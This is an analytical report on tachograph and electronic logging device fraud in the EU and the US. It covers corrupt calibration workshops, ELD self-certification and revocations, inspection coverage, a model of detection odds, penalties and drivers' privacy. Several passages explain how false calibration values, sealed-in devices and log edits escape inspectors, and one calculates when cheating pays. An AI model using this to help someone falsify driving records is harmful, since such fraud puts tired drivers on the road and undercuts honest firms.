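Member states must prevent conflicts of interest between workshops and transport firms, and take additional measures where the risk is serious. The regulation does not specify these measures or ban transport firms from owning workshops.

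### A valid calibration from a corrupt workshop

Member states drew on workshops that had worked on analogue tachographs to service the digital ones, and tried to exclude any with a history of fraud. The Joint Research Centre estimated that around 30% of the analogue workshops had such a history, the European Commission reported in 2011. The estimate is rough and covers only the analogue period. Police and inspectorates still questioned whether the remaining workshops could be trusted.

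The European Commission worried that a workshop that was honest when approved could later develop a close commercial relationship with a haulier. It was also concerned that some hauliers had their own workshops, a problem that seemed particularly pronounced in Germany. The same owner could then profit from extra driving and certify the device that was supposed to record it.

Suppose a truck produces 8,000 pulses per kilometre, and a corrupt workshop enters 8,800 in the tachograph. The tachograph then records only 91% of the true speed and distance. A speed limiter that relies on the tachograph would let the truck reach 99 km/h while the record shows 90. The 9 km/h difference is just below the 10 km/h that triggers a motion conflict in a smart tachograph.

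An inspector who checks this truck finds a calibration made with a genuine card by an approved workshop. The seal numbers match, the plaque agrees with the vehicle unit's memory, and the download has a valid signature. In the Cartagena case, officers exposed the fraud by comparing the tachograph's current settings with those stored by the workshop. Here they match because the workshop stored the false value. The inspector would have to measure the truck again or compare the record with a known distance, such as a 500 km trip that the tachograph shows as 455 km. Even then, the workshop could claim that someone had mistyped a number.

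A corrupt workshop can also hide driving time, which a false calibration value doesn't do. It can leave a manipulation device on the sensor and seal it in. Inspectors would then be less likely to look behind the official seal. If the firm returned to the same workshop two years later, the people who sealed the device in would be the ones checking for it. Inspectors also rely on workshops to examine trucks suspected of fraud, so they need to avoid sending a truck to a workshop that helped falsify its record.

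The European Commission said that audits rarely catch this kind of fraud and considered a surprise second calibration more effective. Dutch authorities arranged such checks at random by calling the nearest inspector, who had the workshop repeat a calibration it had just finished. Even with its files in order for an audit, a dishonest workshop would struggle to explain why the same truck gave a different result an hour later.

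In 2011, the quality and frequency of workshop audits varied greatly between member states, as did the amount of fraud the audits detected. A country that reported few corrupt workshops may therefore have had honest workshops, or its audits may have been too weak to find the corrupt ones. The 2014 regulation set minimum audit frequencies, but these do little to improve the quality of the audits.

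### American makers certify themselves

Most commercial truck drivers in the United States must record their hours with an electronic logging device, or ELD. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) keeps the list of permitted devices. Suppliers have been able to certify and register their own products since February 2016, and the devices became mandatory in December 2017, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process*.

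FMCSA had not tested electronic logging devices (ELDs), inspected their hardware or validated their software before listing them, according to the consultant Brandon Wiseman, cited in *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System* (Lockridge, 2025). Industry sources told Lockridge that some ELD providers, whose staff have remote access to the logs, edit them for customers and leave no record of the edits. By contrast, no tachograph card lets its holder edit records of past driving, and this includes workshop cards issued to the manufacturer's own staff.

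*FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) reports FMCSA's examples of log tampering. Some providers allegedly ran a support line that transport firms could call to erase driving time and create false rest periods while their trucks were on the road. Others uploaded falsified logs during roadside inspections. Some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 mph, which shortens the recorded driving time. A 260-mile trip that takes four hours at 65 mph would be logged as two.

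The regulator has removed devices at a rising rate. The table combines figures from FreightWaves' *Revoked ELDs up 62% so far in 2025* (2025) and *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026), CDLLife's *Truckers back to paper logs as FMCSA removes 12 ELDs from* (2026), and Lockridge. The figure for early 2026 is the difference between two published totals.

| Period | Devices revoked |
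|---|---|
| 2024 | 21 |
| 2025 | 38 |
| 1 January to 20 May 2026 | 41 |
| 12 November 2026 | 121, plus 12 that providers withdrew themselves |

After a revocation, transport firms have 60 days to install another device, and in the meantime their drivers go back to paper logs, which are even easier to falsify. Zach Meiborg, who owns a trucking company, told Lockridge that revoked providers copy their code and start a new company the following week. *Uncovering the ELD Software Security Gaps* (Wilkens, 2026) reports that researchers at NMFTA, a trucking industry association, found that dozens of registered devices may share the same software platforms. If so, revoking one device leaves others with the same weakness on the list. Two of the 12 devices revoked in May 2026 came from providers with the same address and owners as one accused of editing logs on demand for a fleet of 200 trucks, according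 to Overdrive's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry*.

In December 2025, FMCSA announced what it called a complete overhaul of its vetting. Staff now check each applicant's contact details, technical specifications and pictures of the device, and compare the application with earlier ones, including those for revoked devices. They then approve the application, reject it, ask for more information or examine it further. This should make it harder for a banned provider to return under a new name. But makers still certify their own devices, and FMCSA doesn't test them.

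The American Trucking Associations (ATA), which represents transport firms, goes further in its November 2026 plan and calls for independent certification of the kind Canada already has (Lockridge 2026, *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*). FMCSA's head, Derek Barrs, had said in late October that changes to certification were being prepared (Garner-Bunch 2026, *FMCSA's Barrs*).

### Would independent certification have prevented this?

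Independent testing would probably have kept some of these devices off the market. Evaluators required to confirm that nobody could secretly change a stored record should have rejected a product with a function for making unlogged edits. Self-certification left that judgement to companies that could sell the function to customers who wanted to cheat.

A provider could still pass a test before sale with a version that lacks the editing function, then add the function in a later update. The EU's rules on software changes address this risk, but the tachograph's design probably matters at least as much. It keeps the original record in the truck and has no function that lets anyone, including the manufacturer, edit it. If the United States adopted independent certification but left providers in control of the logs, it would get only part of that protection.

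American firms can also falsify logs without a dishonest provider's help. After a truck hit a bus in 2022, federal investigators found that the transport firm, Triton Logistics, had created fictitious drivers in its logging system. A driver who ran out of hours could call the office, which logged in an invented colleague so that he could keep driving. A European firm would need a second driver card to do this. A card is harder to get than a new user account, but the cases of ghosting and borrowed cards show that it is possible.

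The revocation figures can't show that Americans cheat more than Europeans, because they depend on how hard the regulator looks, and a device can lose its registration without any fraud. The only reason FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026) gives for the November revocations is failure to meet federal registration requirements. The figures also count devices, some of which may have had very few users. In Europe, where makers have to pass outside tests, known fraud mostly involves the sensor, the driver card or the workshop.

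ATA's plan also cites an analysis by the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of inspectors, which found that fleets with ELD tampering violations had a 56% higher rate of reportable crashes. Tampering may contribute by putting tired drivers on the road, but firms that falsify logs may also neglect brakes and training. Canada would be a better comparison than Europe for judging certification, because it requires independent tests for the same general type of device. If providers there tampered less under similar inspections, that would be much stronger evidence for independent certification than the number of devices FMCSA has revoked.

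## How much fraud do inspections catch?

Nobody knows what share of tachograph fraud inspections catch, because inspectors record a truck as compliant if they miss its hidden manipulation device. Published figures do show how many records inspectors check and what they find. These figures allow a rough estimate of how likely a cheat is to be caught under different assumptions.

### How much do inspectors check?

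EU law requires each member state to check at least 3% of the days worked by drivers whose vehicles need a tachograph. In 2021 and 2022 inspectors checked 111.7 million working days, or 4.7% of the total, according to the European Commission's *32nd report from the Commission on the implementation of the social legislation* (2024). The share was 6.3% in 2015–2016. Romania checked 21.3%, while six countries missed the 3% minimum, including Ireland (0.7%) and Malta (0.5%).

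These percentages are based on days of records, and a single check covers many days. At the roadside, inspectors stopped 3.56 million vehicles and checked an average of 19 working days per driver. They also visited 84,128 firms and checked about 68 days of records for each of 582,218 drivers.

Inspectors therefore visit the average firm once every 22 years and stop the average vehicle about once every three years, if the numbers of firms and vehicles in a 2011 impact assessment still roughly hold. The assessment, the European Commission's *Measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph system*, put these at about 930,000 haulage and passenger firms using tachographs and six million vehicles. Inspectors probably check trucks on busy international routes and firms with a poor risk rating more often.

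Officers may also have given a checked day only a quick look. Of the 60,040 who took part in checks, 28% had training in analysing digital tachograph records. The number of trained officers had fallen from 20,058 to 17,081 in two years, and the number of devices for reading the records had fallen from about 13,000 to 8,336. According to the European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024), Romania, which checked the largest share of days, reported no such devices, though that may be a gap in its reporting.

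### What do they find?

Member states reported about 3.03 million offences for the two years, or 2.7 for every 100 working days checked. Inspectors found half of them at the roadside and half at firms' premises.

| Type of offence | Roadside | Premises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing driving-time records | 19% | 35% | 27% |
| Insufficient rest | 24% | 15% | 19% |
| Insufficient breaks | 15% | 20% | 18% |
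| Excess driving time | 19% | 9% | 14% |
| Recording equipment | 11% | 13% | 12% |
| Missing records of other work | 12% | 8% | 10% |

The "recording equipment" category combines tachographs that don't work properly with those that someone has misused or manipulated. For roadside checks, the European Commission also reports the two groups separately, and each accounts for about 6% of offences. Six per cent of the 1.53 million offences is roughly 92,000 cases of misuse or manipulation, or 2.6 for every 100 vehicles stopped. In 2019–2020 the share was 4% of a smaller total, or about 54,000 cases. The increase could mean more fraud, better detection or both.

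At firms' premises, offences involving recording equipment rose from 26,926 to 192,810, but the published figures don't separate manipulation from malfunction. The Netherlands may account for part of this sevenfold increase. It checked more than nine times as many drivers at firms' premises as before, and recording equipment made up 53% of the offences it found there.

Some fraud is probably counted under other categories. The European Commission takes the many records missing at firms' premises as a sign that firms struggle to store their data, but a firm that deleted an incriminating file would appear in the same row of the table as one whose hard disk failed. National authorities also reported that drivers often record unloading as rest, but the statistics have no separate category for false entries.

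Offence rates differ too much between countries for drivers' behaviour alone to explain. Cyprus reported 12.4 offences per 100 working days and Latvia 0.08, about 155 times fewer. Latvia's rate fell from above 11 in 2017–2018 to 0.2 two years later. A change in how officers checked or counted offences is a more likely explanation than such a rapid improvement among drivers. Romania found only 0.18 offences per 100 working days despite checking so many.

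The European Commission concludes that checks at premises are more efficient than roadside checks because they detect 3.81 offences per 100 working days, compared with 2.11. Excluding offences for missing driving-time records, the rates are about 2.5 and 1.7. But the comparison doesn't account for the time inspectors spend, or for the fact that inspectors often choose a firm because they already suspect it.

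Only 2% of the vehicles stopped in 2021–2022 had a smart tachograph, so the figures provide little evidence of how well satellite positioning and the radio query expose fraud.

The statistics should become more useful from the 2027–2028 reporting period, when member states must use the form in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/907* (2026). The form has separate lines for incorrect functioning, for misuse or manipulation, and for the wrong version of tachograph, in both roadside checks and checks at premises. Member states must also report how many checks found no offence, how many they made because of a firm's risk rating, and how many remote-detection devices their inspectors have.

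Anyone will be able to use the number of clean checks to calculate how often a check finds an offence. But the form doesn't show how many of the checks based on risk ratings were clean, so readers won't be able to tell whether the ratings pick out offenders better than chance. It also omits the number of radio queries and the share that led inspectors to an offence.

### How common is manipulation?

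In its 2011 impact assessment, the European Commission said that quantitative historical data on fraud were not available. It worked from several partial figures instead:

- Euro Contrôle Route, a group of European road inspectorates, had data suggesting that 9% of the vehicles its members checked broke the social rules, which cover driving time, rest and the tachograph. About a quarter of those broke the tachograph rules in particular.
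- Member states reported about 300,000 recording-equipment offences from nine million roadside checks in 2007–2008. The Commission took this to mean that 3% of the trucks misused or manipulated their tachographs, although one truck can account for several offences and the category may have included malfunctions.
- British authorities had found fraud or manipulation in 10–20% of their roadside checks, according to informal information from Euro Contrôle Route and the police network TISPOL.

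The Commission then estimated the shares for the whole fleet. Because inspectors tend to pick suspicious trucks, it assumed that the social rules were broken about half as often in the fleet as in the checks, which gave 5%. For the tachograph rules it assumed 2%, a smaller reduction, because many of these offences go undetected. Both numbers are assumptions, and the Commission's reasons explain the direction of the adjustments but not their size.

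The Commission converted the two shares into 180,000 and 45,000 vehicles, but these counts cannot both be right. Five per cent of six million vehicles would be 300,000, and 2% would be 120,000. Because 45,000 is exactly a quarter of 180,000, the Commission may have used the proportion from the Euro Contrôle Route data instead of its own 2%.

The two enforcement networks also told the Commission that around 40% of the fraud they knew about involved driver cards, and around 30% involved magnets and similar devices. Officers can spot a card with the wrong photo more easily than altered software, so these shares may understate software tampering.

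Later figures from the Netherlands are more specific. *Fraude met tachografen staat handhaving rij- en rusttijden in de weg*, a warning that the Dutch transport inspectorate (ILT) published in December 2018, lists the results of several checks. The figure for targeted inspections comes from an answer that ILT supplied for parliament in 2017.

| Check | Trucks with manipulation |
|---|---|
| Zeeland, October 2017 | 11 of 222, or 5% |
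| Figure reported by the business association evofenedex, November 2017 | 6% |
| ILT's targeted inspections, 2017 | About one in six, or 17% |
| Belgium, May 2017 | 25% |
| Dutch part of a joint Benelux check | 10 of 33, or 30% |

The highest figure comes from only 33 trucks. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly have been between 17% and 47%.

The inspected trucks were probably not a random sample. When members of parliament asked whether thousands of trucks with manipulated software were on Dutch roads, the transport minister replied that the Dutch transport inspectorate (ILT) selects vehicles by risk, so the number of cases found does not show how widespread manipulation is (Tweede Kamer, *Oneerlijke mededinging in wegtransport*, 2017).

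Selecting suspicious trucks for inspection makes fraud look more common than it is, while missing well-hidden devices makes it look rarer. The hit rate, meaning the share of checks that expose manipulation, is p × r × s, where p is the share of all trucks with manipulated tachographs, r is how many times more common these trucks are among those selected than among all trucks, and s is the chance that checking one of them exposes the manipulation.

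ILT's hit rate of one in six is consistent with very different rates of manipulation across all trucks. If manipulation is eight times as common among the selected trucks as among all trucks, and inspectors find every case, only 2% of all trucks have manipulated tachographs. If it is just twice as common and inspectors find a quarter of the cases, the share is 33%. The hit rate doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth, because we don't know how much more common manipulation is among the selected trucks or what share of cases inspectors find.

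Changes in the hit rate are also hard to interpret. In trans.info's *Authorities in Netherlands calculate annual losses caused by tachograph manipulation*, ILT inspector Bert van Voorthuizen says that up to 30% of checks succeed when inspectors discover the latest method of manipulation, and that when the rate drops, they know someone has invented a new one. But the rate would also drop if operators stopped cheating, so he is assuming that they haven't.

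ILT also suspected that hidden tachograph fraud might be why it was finding fewer breaches of the driving and rest rules. In a criminal investigation in 2017 and 2018, it examined five tachographs with altered software, all installed by an approved workshop that had not reported the manipulation. New methods like these were barely visible at the roadside, and some were discovered only after extensive investigation. ILT concluded that it could no longer guarantee good enforcement of driving and rest times.

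To find p, an inspectorate would have to choose trucks at random and thoroughly examine each one, including its software, in a workshop. None of the estimates above used this method. Each examination would take hours, and most of the owners would be innocent, which may explain why inspectorates prefer targeted checks.

### Does tachograph fraud cost the Netherlands €800 million a year?

ILT estimates that tachograph fraud causes €700–800 million a year in social damage in the Netherlands, according to trans.info, which doesn't explain how the inspectorate calculated the figure.

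ILT usually estimates the damage from breaches in a year by multiplying their number by the average damage from each one, as described in its annual risk analysis (ILT, 2020). If ILT used this method for tachograph fraud, its estimate depends on the number of breaches, which nobody has measured.

The Dutch estimate looks high beside two others. ILT (2023) puts the damage from all unsafe road freight in the Netherlands at €221 million a year, based on about 26 deaths and 215 serious injuries. The previous edition used a figure of 1,187 serious injuries, and part of the drop comes from a new definition of a serious injury. ILT warns against treating any of these amounts as absolute values. In 2011, the European Commission estimated that accidents caused by tired truck drivers cost €2.2 billion, apparently for the whole EU. The higher Dutch estimate would be about a third of that.

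The €700–800 million may include things the other estimates leave out, such as losses to honest competitors. In 2020 ILT's category for road freight covered market distortion as well as safety. The figure shows that the inspectorate considers the problem serious, but it is poor evidence of how much fraud there is.

### How likely is a cheat to be caught?

The coverage figures can be used for a rough calculation. Let c be the share of working days that inspectors check, s the chance that a check exposes the fraud, and k the number of days on which a driver cheats. On any one of those days, the chance that the fraud comes to light is c × s, and the chance that it doesn't is 1 − cs. The chance that at least one of the k days gives the driver away is therefore:

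1 − (1 − cs)^k

With c at the EU average of 4.7%, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that a check exposes the fraud | 5 days of fraud | 20 days | 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21% | 62% | 99% |
| 25% | 6% | 21% | 69% |
| 5% | 1% | 5% | 21% |

If inspectors recognised every fraudulent record, checking less than 5% of days would be enough to catch most drivers who cheat regularly. But if only one check in 20 exposes the device a driver uses, the driver could cheat about twice a week for a year under the same rate of checks and still have a 79% chance of not being caught. The chance of catching a driver on a day they cheat is the share of days checked multiplied by the chance that a check exposes the fraud, so doubling the quality of checks would help as much as doubling their number.

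These results are only illustrative, because the values of s are invented and the formula treats each day as an independent chance of detection, whereas in practice inspectors check days in clusters. Suppose inspectors always check blocks of 20 consecutive working days, which is close to the roadside average, and recognise every fraudulent record. If a driver cheats on 20 days in a row within one block, inspectors see either all of them or none, and the chance of detection is 4.7% instead of the formula's 62%. If the 20 days fall across two blocks, the chance is about 9%. If the driver spreads them over two years, it is much closer to 62%. However, an inspector who sees 20 false days together has more evidence than one who sees a single day, which should raise s.

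The result also depends on what an s of 25% means. Every check might have a one-in-four chance of exposing any device, or inspectors might always recognise a quarter of the devices in use and never recognise the others. Under the second reading, the chance of detection after 20 days of fraud is about 15% instead of 21%, and it never rises above 25%, however long the fraud continues. ILT describes new methods that are almost invisible at the roadside, which suggests that the second reading is closer to reality, at least for altered software.

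Targeted checks raise the chance of detection. If a firm's risk rating triples the share of its days that inspectors check, and s is 25%, they would have a 51% chance of detecting fraud committed on 20 days. But this helps only against firms that inspectors already have a reason to suspect.

An inspectorate could measure s directly by fitting known manipulation devices to its own trucks and sending them through ordinary checks. This would be much cheaper than examining a random sample of the fleet, but the result would apply only to the devices tested.

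### What does a cheat risk?

EU law requires penalties to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, but each member state sets its own. The amounts for Denmark, Estonia and the Netherlands come from the European Commission.

| Country | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Denmark | 500 to 6,000 kroner for the driver and 1,000 to 12,000 (about €1,600) for the firm, depending on the infringement |
| Estonia | Up to €400 for damaging the tachograph or failing to use it |
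| Italy | €866 to €3,464 for a manipulated or broken tachograph, and loss of the driving licence for up to three months |
| Netherlands | €100 to €10,375, depending on how serious the infringement is |
| Spain | Prison is possible, according to trans.info |

Fines for separate offences can add up, as they did for the driver at Rødbyhavn. Lithuania raised its penalties two- to fivefold in 2022 and now treats using another driver's card as seriously as manipulating the tachograph.

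Penalties often go beyond the fine. *Dutch authorities fine two hauliers over €10,000 for tachograph manipulation* (trans.info, 2021) reports that when inspectors found a manipulated tachograph on the A1 motorway in February 2021, the firm also had to pay for a new one and the driver was banned from driving for 45 hours. Serious infringements can also lead to a firm losing the "good repute" it needs to keep its transport licence, which would be far worse for a large haulier than a fine of €10,375.

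Dutch inspectors cannot seize the truck because the fines fall under administrative rather than criminal law, according to trans.info's *ILT denies claims it is too soft on haulage cheats*. In 2018 ILT, the Dutch inspectorate, complained that penalties were out of proportion to the profits. Edwin Schoonus, one of its senior inspectors, said in an interview that manipulation equipment usually costs around €3,000 and earns a transport firm much more than that.

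For a firm that faces the highest Dutch fine and an s of 25%, the detection formula gives an expected fine of 21% of €10,375, or about €2,200, after 20 days of fraud. Adding the price of the device brings the total cost to about €5,200, or €260 a day. After 100 days the expected fine is about €7,200, but the total cost per day has fallen to roughly €100. If the 320 hidden kilometres in the magnet example earned the firm 50 cents each after fuel and other costs, the profit would be €160 a night, so the device would lose money over 20 nights but make money over 100. A single capped fine therefore deters occasional cheating better than habitual cheating, unless the firm also risks its licence.

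Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice in 2021 weakened deterrence further. In March the court ruled that a driver who cannot produce tachograph discs for several days within the inspection period commits only one infringement and gets only one penalty. A driver whose discs would reveal many offences may therefore do better to produce none. In September it ruled that a member state could not penalise a tachograph offence committed in another member state. Dutch authorities told the European Commission that this restriction caused them problems, and EU legislators removed it in April 2024.

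Authorities can also act against those who supply and install manipulation devices, as Sweden's new ban on the devices allows. In 2018 ILT found them hard to prosecute because Dutch law did not punish possession of a manipulated tachograph. ILT has since tried to take down online shops that sell the devices, which Schoonus said takes little effort and works well, at least in the short term. One truck manufacturer told all its European workshops to check during maintenance for devices that interfere with the tachograph.

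### Has compliance improved?

The evidence that any of this has improved compliance is weak. Bulgarian authorities told the European Commission that higher penalties had reduced traffic offences and made the roads safer. But Bulgaria's rate of driving-time and tachograph offences was already among the lowest in the EU, and it rose from 0.1 to 0.2 per 100 working days in 2021–2022. Some other member states reported that frequent checks teach drivers and employers the rules and change their behaviour. This is plausible, especially for people who break complicated rules by mistake, but it is based on the inspectors' own impression of their work.

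The European Commission's figures don't show that compliance improved after the EU reformed its road transport rules in 2020, although the Commission says it did. The offence rate was about 2.6 per 100 working days in 2015–2016, 2.7 in 2017–2018, 2.1 in 2019–2020 and 2.7 in 2021–2022. The latest increase may mean that inspectors became better at finding offences, but that would be evidence of better enforcement, and compliance could have risen or fallen.

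## How is drivers' privacy protected?

A tachograph records all drivers, including those who follow the rules. A year of its data could reveal when a driver started work each day, where the truck was parked overnight and how long the driver rested. Many long-distance drivers sleep in the cab, so the record also covers part of their private lives. EU law sets fairly detailed limits on how the state may use this information, but employers hold far more of it and face fewer practical obstacles to using it.

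### The limits of 2014

The European Union put four main privacy limits into the original text of its 2014 regulation:

- Under Article 7, personal data from the tachograph could serve only to check compliance with the tachograph rules and the driving-time rules.
- Under Article 8, the tachograph could permanently store the truck's position only at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving.
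- Under Article 9, the tachograph sends data by radio only when an inspector's equipment requests them. Inspectors must delete the data within three hours unless they indicate manipulation or misuse, and must also delete them if the roadside check doesn't confirm the suspicion. A query may never lead to an automatic penalty.
- Under Article 10, an outside device, such as a phone running a fleet-management app, may receive personal data only after the driver has given verifiable consent.

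Under the 2014 list, the tachograph would have stored only five positions on the invented trip from Belgium to Germany: one at the start of the working day, one at the end, and three in between, at 05:55, 08:55 and 13:40. The eight hours of driving produced three intermediate positions rather than two because the three-hour count carries on from the truck's earlier trips. A track with one position for every second of driving would contain 28,800. The tachograph deletes the positions it uses only to check the motion sensor, so neither a police officer with a control card nor the employer can retrieve a full track.

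The first and last of these few positions show where the driver probably spent the night, which may be the driver's home. Someone might also be able to work out much of the route on a map from the positions in between and the recorded distances and speeds.

No such technical measure enforces the three-hour deletion rule, because by then the data are on the inspector's equipment. Transport firms must tell drivers that remote queries are possible, but nobody has to tell a driver when one has taken place. Drivers can hardly complain about a copy they don't know exists, so they have to trust the authority to delete it.

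### What did the data protection supervisor want?

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) advises EU legislators on privacy. Giovanni Buttarelli, then the assistant supervisor, warned in the EDPS's *Recording equipment in road transport* (2011) that the new tachograph could be "extremely privacy-invasive" without adequate safeguards. The EDPS's *Opinion of the European Data Protection Supervisor* (2011) gives the full assessment of the Commission's proposal. Legislators met some of the EDPS's main requests in the 2014 regulation.

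| EDPS's request | Result in 2014 |
|---|---|
| A closed list of the data that inspectors can read by radio | Included, with 11 entries |
| No automatic penalties after a radio query | Included |
| The types of recorded data named in the regulation itself, not in a technical annex | Included |
| Drivers' free consent before outside applications use their data | "Verifiable" consent |
| A ban on devices meant mainly to let employers watch employees in real time | Not in Articles 7 to 11, which cover data protection and the smart tachograph |
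| A privacy impact assessment before each technical update | Not in Articles 7 to 11 |

The Commission had proposed listing only the data that the radio link would not send, which would have allowed it to send anything else. The think tank cep objected that the law had to specify which data the link could transmit. Legislators did, however, make the deletion rule less strict than the Commission had proposed, extending the time limit from two hours to three.

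The third request in the table probably mattered most later. The EDPS wanted any change to what tachographs record to go through the full legislative procedure, and Article 11 forbids the Commission from adding to the recorded data when it writes the detailed rules. Tachographs could therefore be required to record more only if Parliament and the Council voted for it publicly, which they did six years later.

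The EDPS also had doubts about merging the driver card with the driving licence, an idea that appealed to people worried about borrowed cards. A licence shows that someone may drive, while a driver card is used to monitor whether that person obeys the rules. The EDPS thought nobody had shown that a merger was the best way to fight card fraud, and wanted a privacy and security assessment first.

### What changed in 2020?

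Comparing the original regulation with the European Union's current text shows how much the 2020 amendment added.

| | 2014 | After the 2020 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Laws that personal data may help enforce | 2 | 11 |
| Stored positions | Start and end of the working day, every three hours of driving | Also border crossings, loading and unloading |
| Radio data | Signs of tampering or misuse, speed and vehicle data | Also excess driving time |
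| Interface for outside devices | Optional | Compulsory in new trucks |
| Deadline for authorities to have radio readers | 2034 | 2024 |

The jump from two laws to 11 slightly overstates the change. Two of the nine additions, on working time and speed limiters, were already among the tachograph's purposes in Article 1 of the 2014 regulation, although Article 7 left them out. Of the seven new ones, three govern who may run a transport firm and who may carry goods or passengers across borders, one covers transport that combines road with rail or water, and three cover the posting of workers. Posted workers are those whose employer sends them temporarily to another member state, and they are entitled to some of that country's pay and conditions.

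All three EU institutions added to the data that tachographs record or share. According to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Statement of the Council's Reasons* (2020), the Commission's proposal already included border crossings. Parliament's amendments added loading and unloading points, and the Council added driving times to the data sent by radio and made the interface compulsory.

The amended Article 7 still allows only necessary data to be processed, but what counts as necessary depends on the purposes of the processing. An inspector needs to know where a truck was loaded to check whether a foreign haulier has carried too many domestic loads, but not to check whether the driver rested. Once legislators had added the check on domestic loads as a purpose, the new data passed the necessity test without any change to the test.

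### The case for the extra data

EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2017)277* (2017) gives the Commission's reasons. An evaluation had found that the driving-time rules were only partly effective in improving working conditions and ensuring fair competition. A firm can obey every limit on driving hours and still undercut its competitors by paying its home country's low wages to drivers who work mostly abroad. Some such firms are "letter-box companies", which have an address in a cheaper country but do little business there.

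EU law allows a foreign haulier to carry up to three domestic loads within seven days after an international delivery, a practice called cabotage. Drivers count as posted workers while they do it. To check compliance with these rules, inspectors need to know where the work took place. According to *Simplification in road transport* (2026), a position paper by the European Transport Workers' Federation, they compare the tachograph's record with the consignment notes and the posting declaration, a form in which the firm reports that its driver is working abroad.

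Suppose a Lithuanian truck delivers a load to Hamburg on Monday and then carries four loads between German cities by Friday. The positions stored under the 2014 rules would show that the truck was in Germany all week, which is legal. The version 2 record can also show four pairs of loading and unloading points, one more than the rules allow. If the firm has consignment notes for only three loads, the inspector knows which load to ask about.

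CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants explain that the tachograph stores a loading position only when the driver reports the operation. If an employer tells a driver not to report a load, the tachograph doesn't store where the loading took place. Border crossings are harder to hide because the tachograph detects them itself.

Drivers can benefit from the extra data too. If a driver works 30 hours in a country where the required pay is €5 an hour higher, the employer owes an extra €150. The recorded border crossings and activities help the driver prove that the money is owed.

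### The case against

Data protection law rests partly on the idea that people should know why an authority collects their data and be able to rely on the stated purpose. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) applied this idea to the tachograph in 2011, when it warned that location data recorded to support inspections should not be used for any incompatible purpose. Drivers had to accept a satellite receiver in the cab to help enforce the rules on driving and rest. The Council of the European Union later described version 2's features as extending enforcement to the rules on cabotage and posting.

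It is debatable whether these purposes are incompatible with the original one. The driving-time rules have always been about fair competition as well as fatigue, and a driver who earns too little has a reason to work too long. The stronger objection is that the argument for the change has no obvious limit. *Regulation (EU) 2020/1054* states that tachographs "should be fully exploited" to make enforcement more cost-effective. Every new truck already has a receiver, a memory and a radio link, so almost any further use will look cheap compared with building a separate system.

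The legislators also said little publicly about how the amendment would reduce privacy. Its preamble doesn't discuss this, and lists opinions from two advisory committees but none from the EDPS. In its 2017 memorandum, the Commission discussed fundamental rights only in terms of working conditions. It had been more careful in 2011, when it consulted the EDPS before and after publishing its proposal and covered privacy in the fundamental rights section of its impact assessment.

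Legislators rewrote Article 7, so they must have given data protection some thought. They also removed its reference to supervision by national data protection authorities, probably because the EU's general data protection law, which took effect in 2018, already provides for that.

### Unions want more records

The drivers' unions supported the expansion of recording. When Parliament agreed its position, the European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF) welcomed the smart tachograph because recorded positions would make the rules on posting and cabotage easier to enforce. In 2026 it opposed any cut in the records, including any shortening of the 56-day period that inspectors can check at the roadside.

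ETF supports recording drivers' work mainly because of pay. Some transport firms have complained on their drivers' behalf that entering loading, waiting and other work by hand is too cumbersome. ETF calls this complaint a "Trojan Horse", because a driver without such entries has no evidence of the extra hours and may be paid only for driving, a practice it says is widespread. It also wants timesheets whose underlying data drivers can trace, to help verify what the tachograph shows.

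ETF's concern about radio queries is that inspectors may rely on them too much. A firm with a bad record can appear low-risk by closing and reopening under a new name. The unions therefore want the queries to complement random checks, not replace them.

The hauliers' association IRU also supports using radio queries to select trucks, according to ETF. In 2010 the two organisations agreed a joint statement on the tachograph's importance and the need to fight fraud. ETF says employers now complain about paperwork, such as the millions of posting declarations they have filed. ETF opposes the employers in this argument, so it may not describe their views fully.

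The union position is good evidence that drivers can have reasons to want a detailed record, but weaker evidence of how individual drivers feel about having their location recorded. A driver may want proof of unpaid hours and still object to an employer knowing where the truck was parked on a Saturday night.

### Can drivers keep anything from their employer?

Article 4 of the regulation gives the transport firm access to the data at all times so that it can meet its legal obligations. The firm must download the records regularly, and the driver can't refuse, so the firm builds up an archive on every driver it employs. An inspector can keep a radio message for at most three hours unless it raises suspicion. The company lock prevents other firms from accessing the data but doesn't restrict the driver's own employer.

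Article 7 also requires member states to protect the data in these archives against uses unrelated to the listed laws. An employer who used the data to find out which drivers take the longest lunches would probably be breaking the rules. But the files are on the employer's computer, and the tachograph cannot prevent or record such a search.

Drivers have more control over live data. Version 1 of the smart tachograph could have a Bluetooth interface with a range of about ten metres, and the technical annex *Requirements for construction, testing, installation, and inspection* (2020) sets out how consent works on it:

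1. A driver inserts a card that the vehicle unit doesn't recognise, and the unit asks whether personal data may leave the vehicle through the interface.
2. The vehicle unit stores the answer.
3. An outside device pairs with the unit and supplies a PIN of at least four digits. Three wrong attempts block it for 30 seconds, and 15 block it until someone enters a separate unlocking code.
4. If the device requests personal data and the driver has not consented, the unit rejects the request. With two drivers on board, it releases only the data of those who agreed.

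Requiring consent protects a driver better against a stranger's phone than against an employer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) had warned that consent is hard to rely on at work, because an employer can press drivers to use an application. The tachograph can verify that a driver selected "yes" but can't detect whether the driver felt pressured to do so.

The division between personal and other data also leaves a gap in this protection. The annex classes the truck's speed as personal, but not its identification number, the time or its total distance. If a device takes two distance readings one minute apart and they differ by 1.5 km, the truck averaged 90 km/h. An employer knows from the work schedule who is driving, so it could calculate the driver's speed without consent.

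An employer can also install a separate satellite tracker. The tachograph's consent procedure doesn't cover it, so the driver has to rely on general data protection and employment law. In 2011, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) proposed a ban aimed at this kind of live monitoring.

### Local storage and the growth of remote access

Local storage has mainly protected drivers from mass searches by the state. An authority that wanted to know where every truck in the country had been last March would have to collect the data from thousands of vehicles and offices. The rule against storing a continuous track also protects drivers, because even an inspector who breaks the law can't read positions that the device has deleted.

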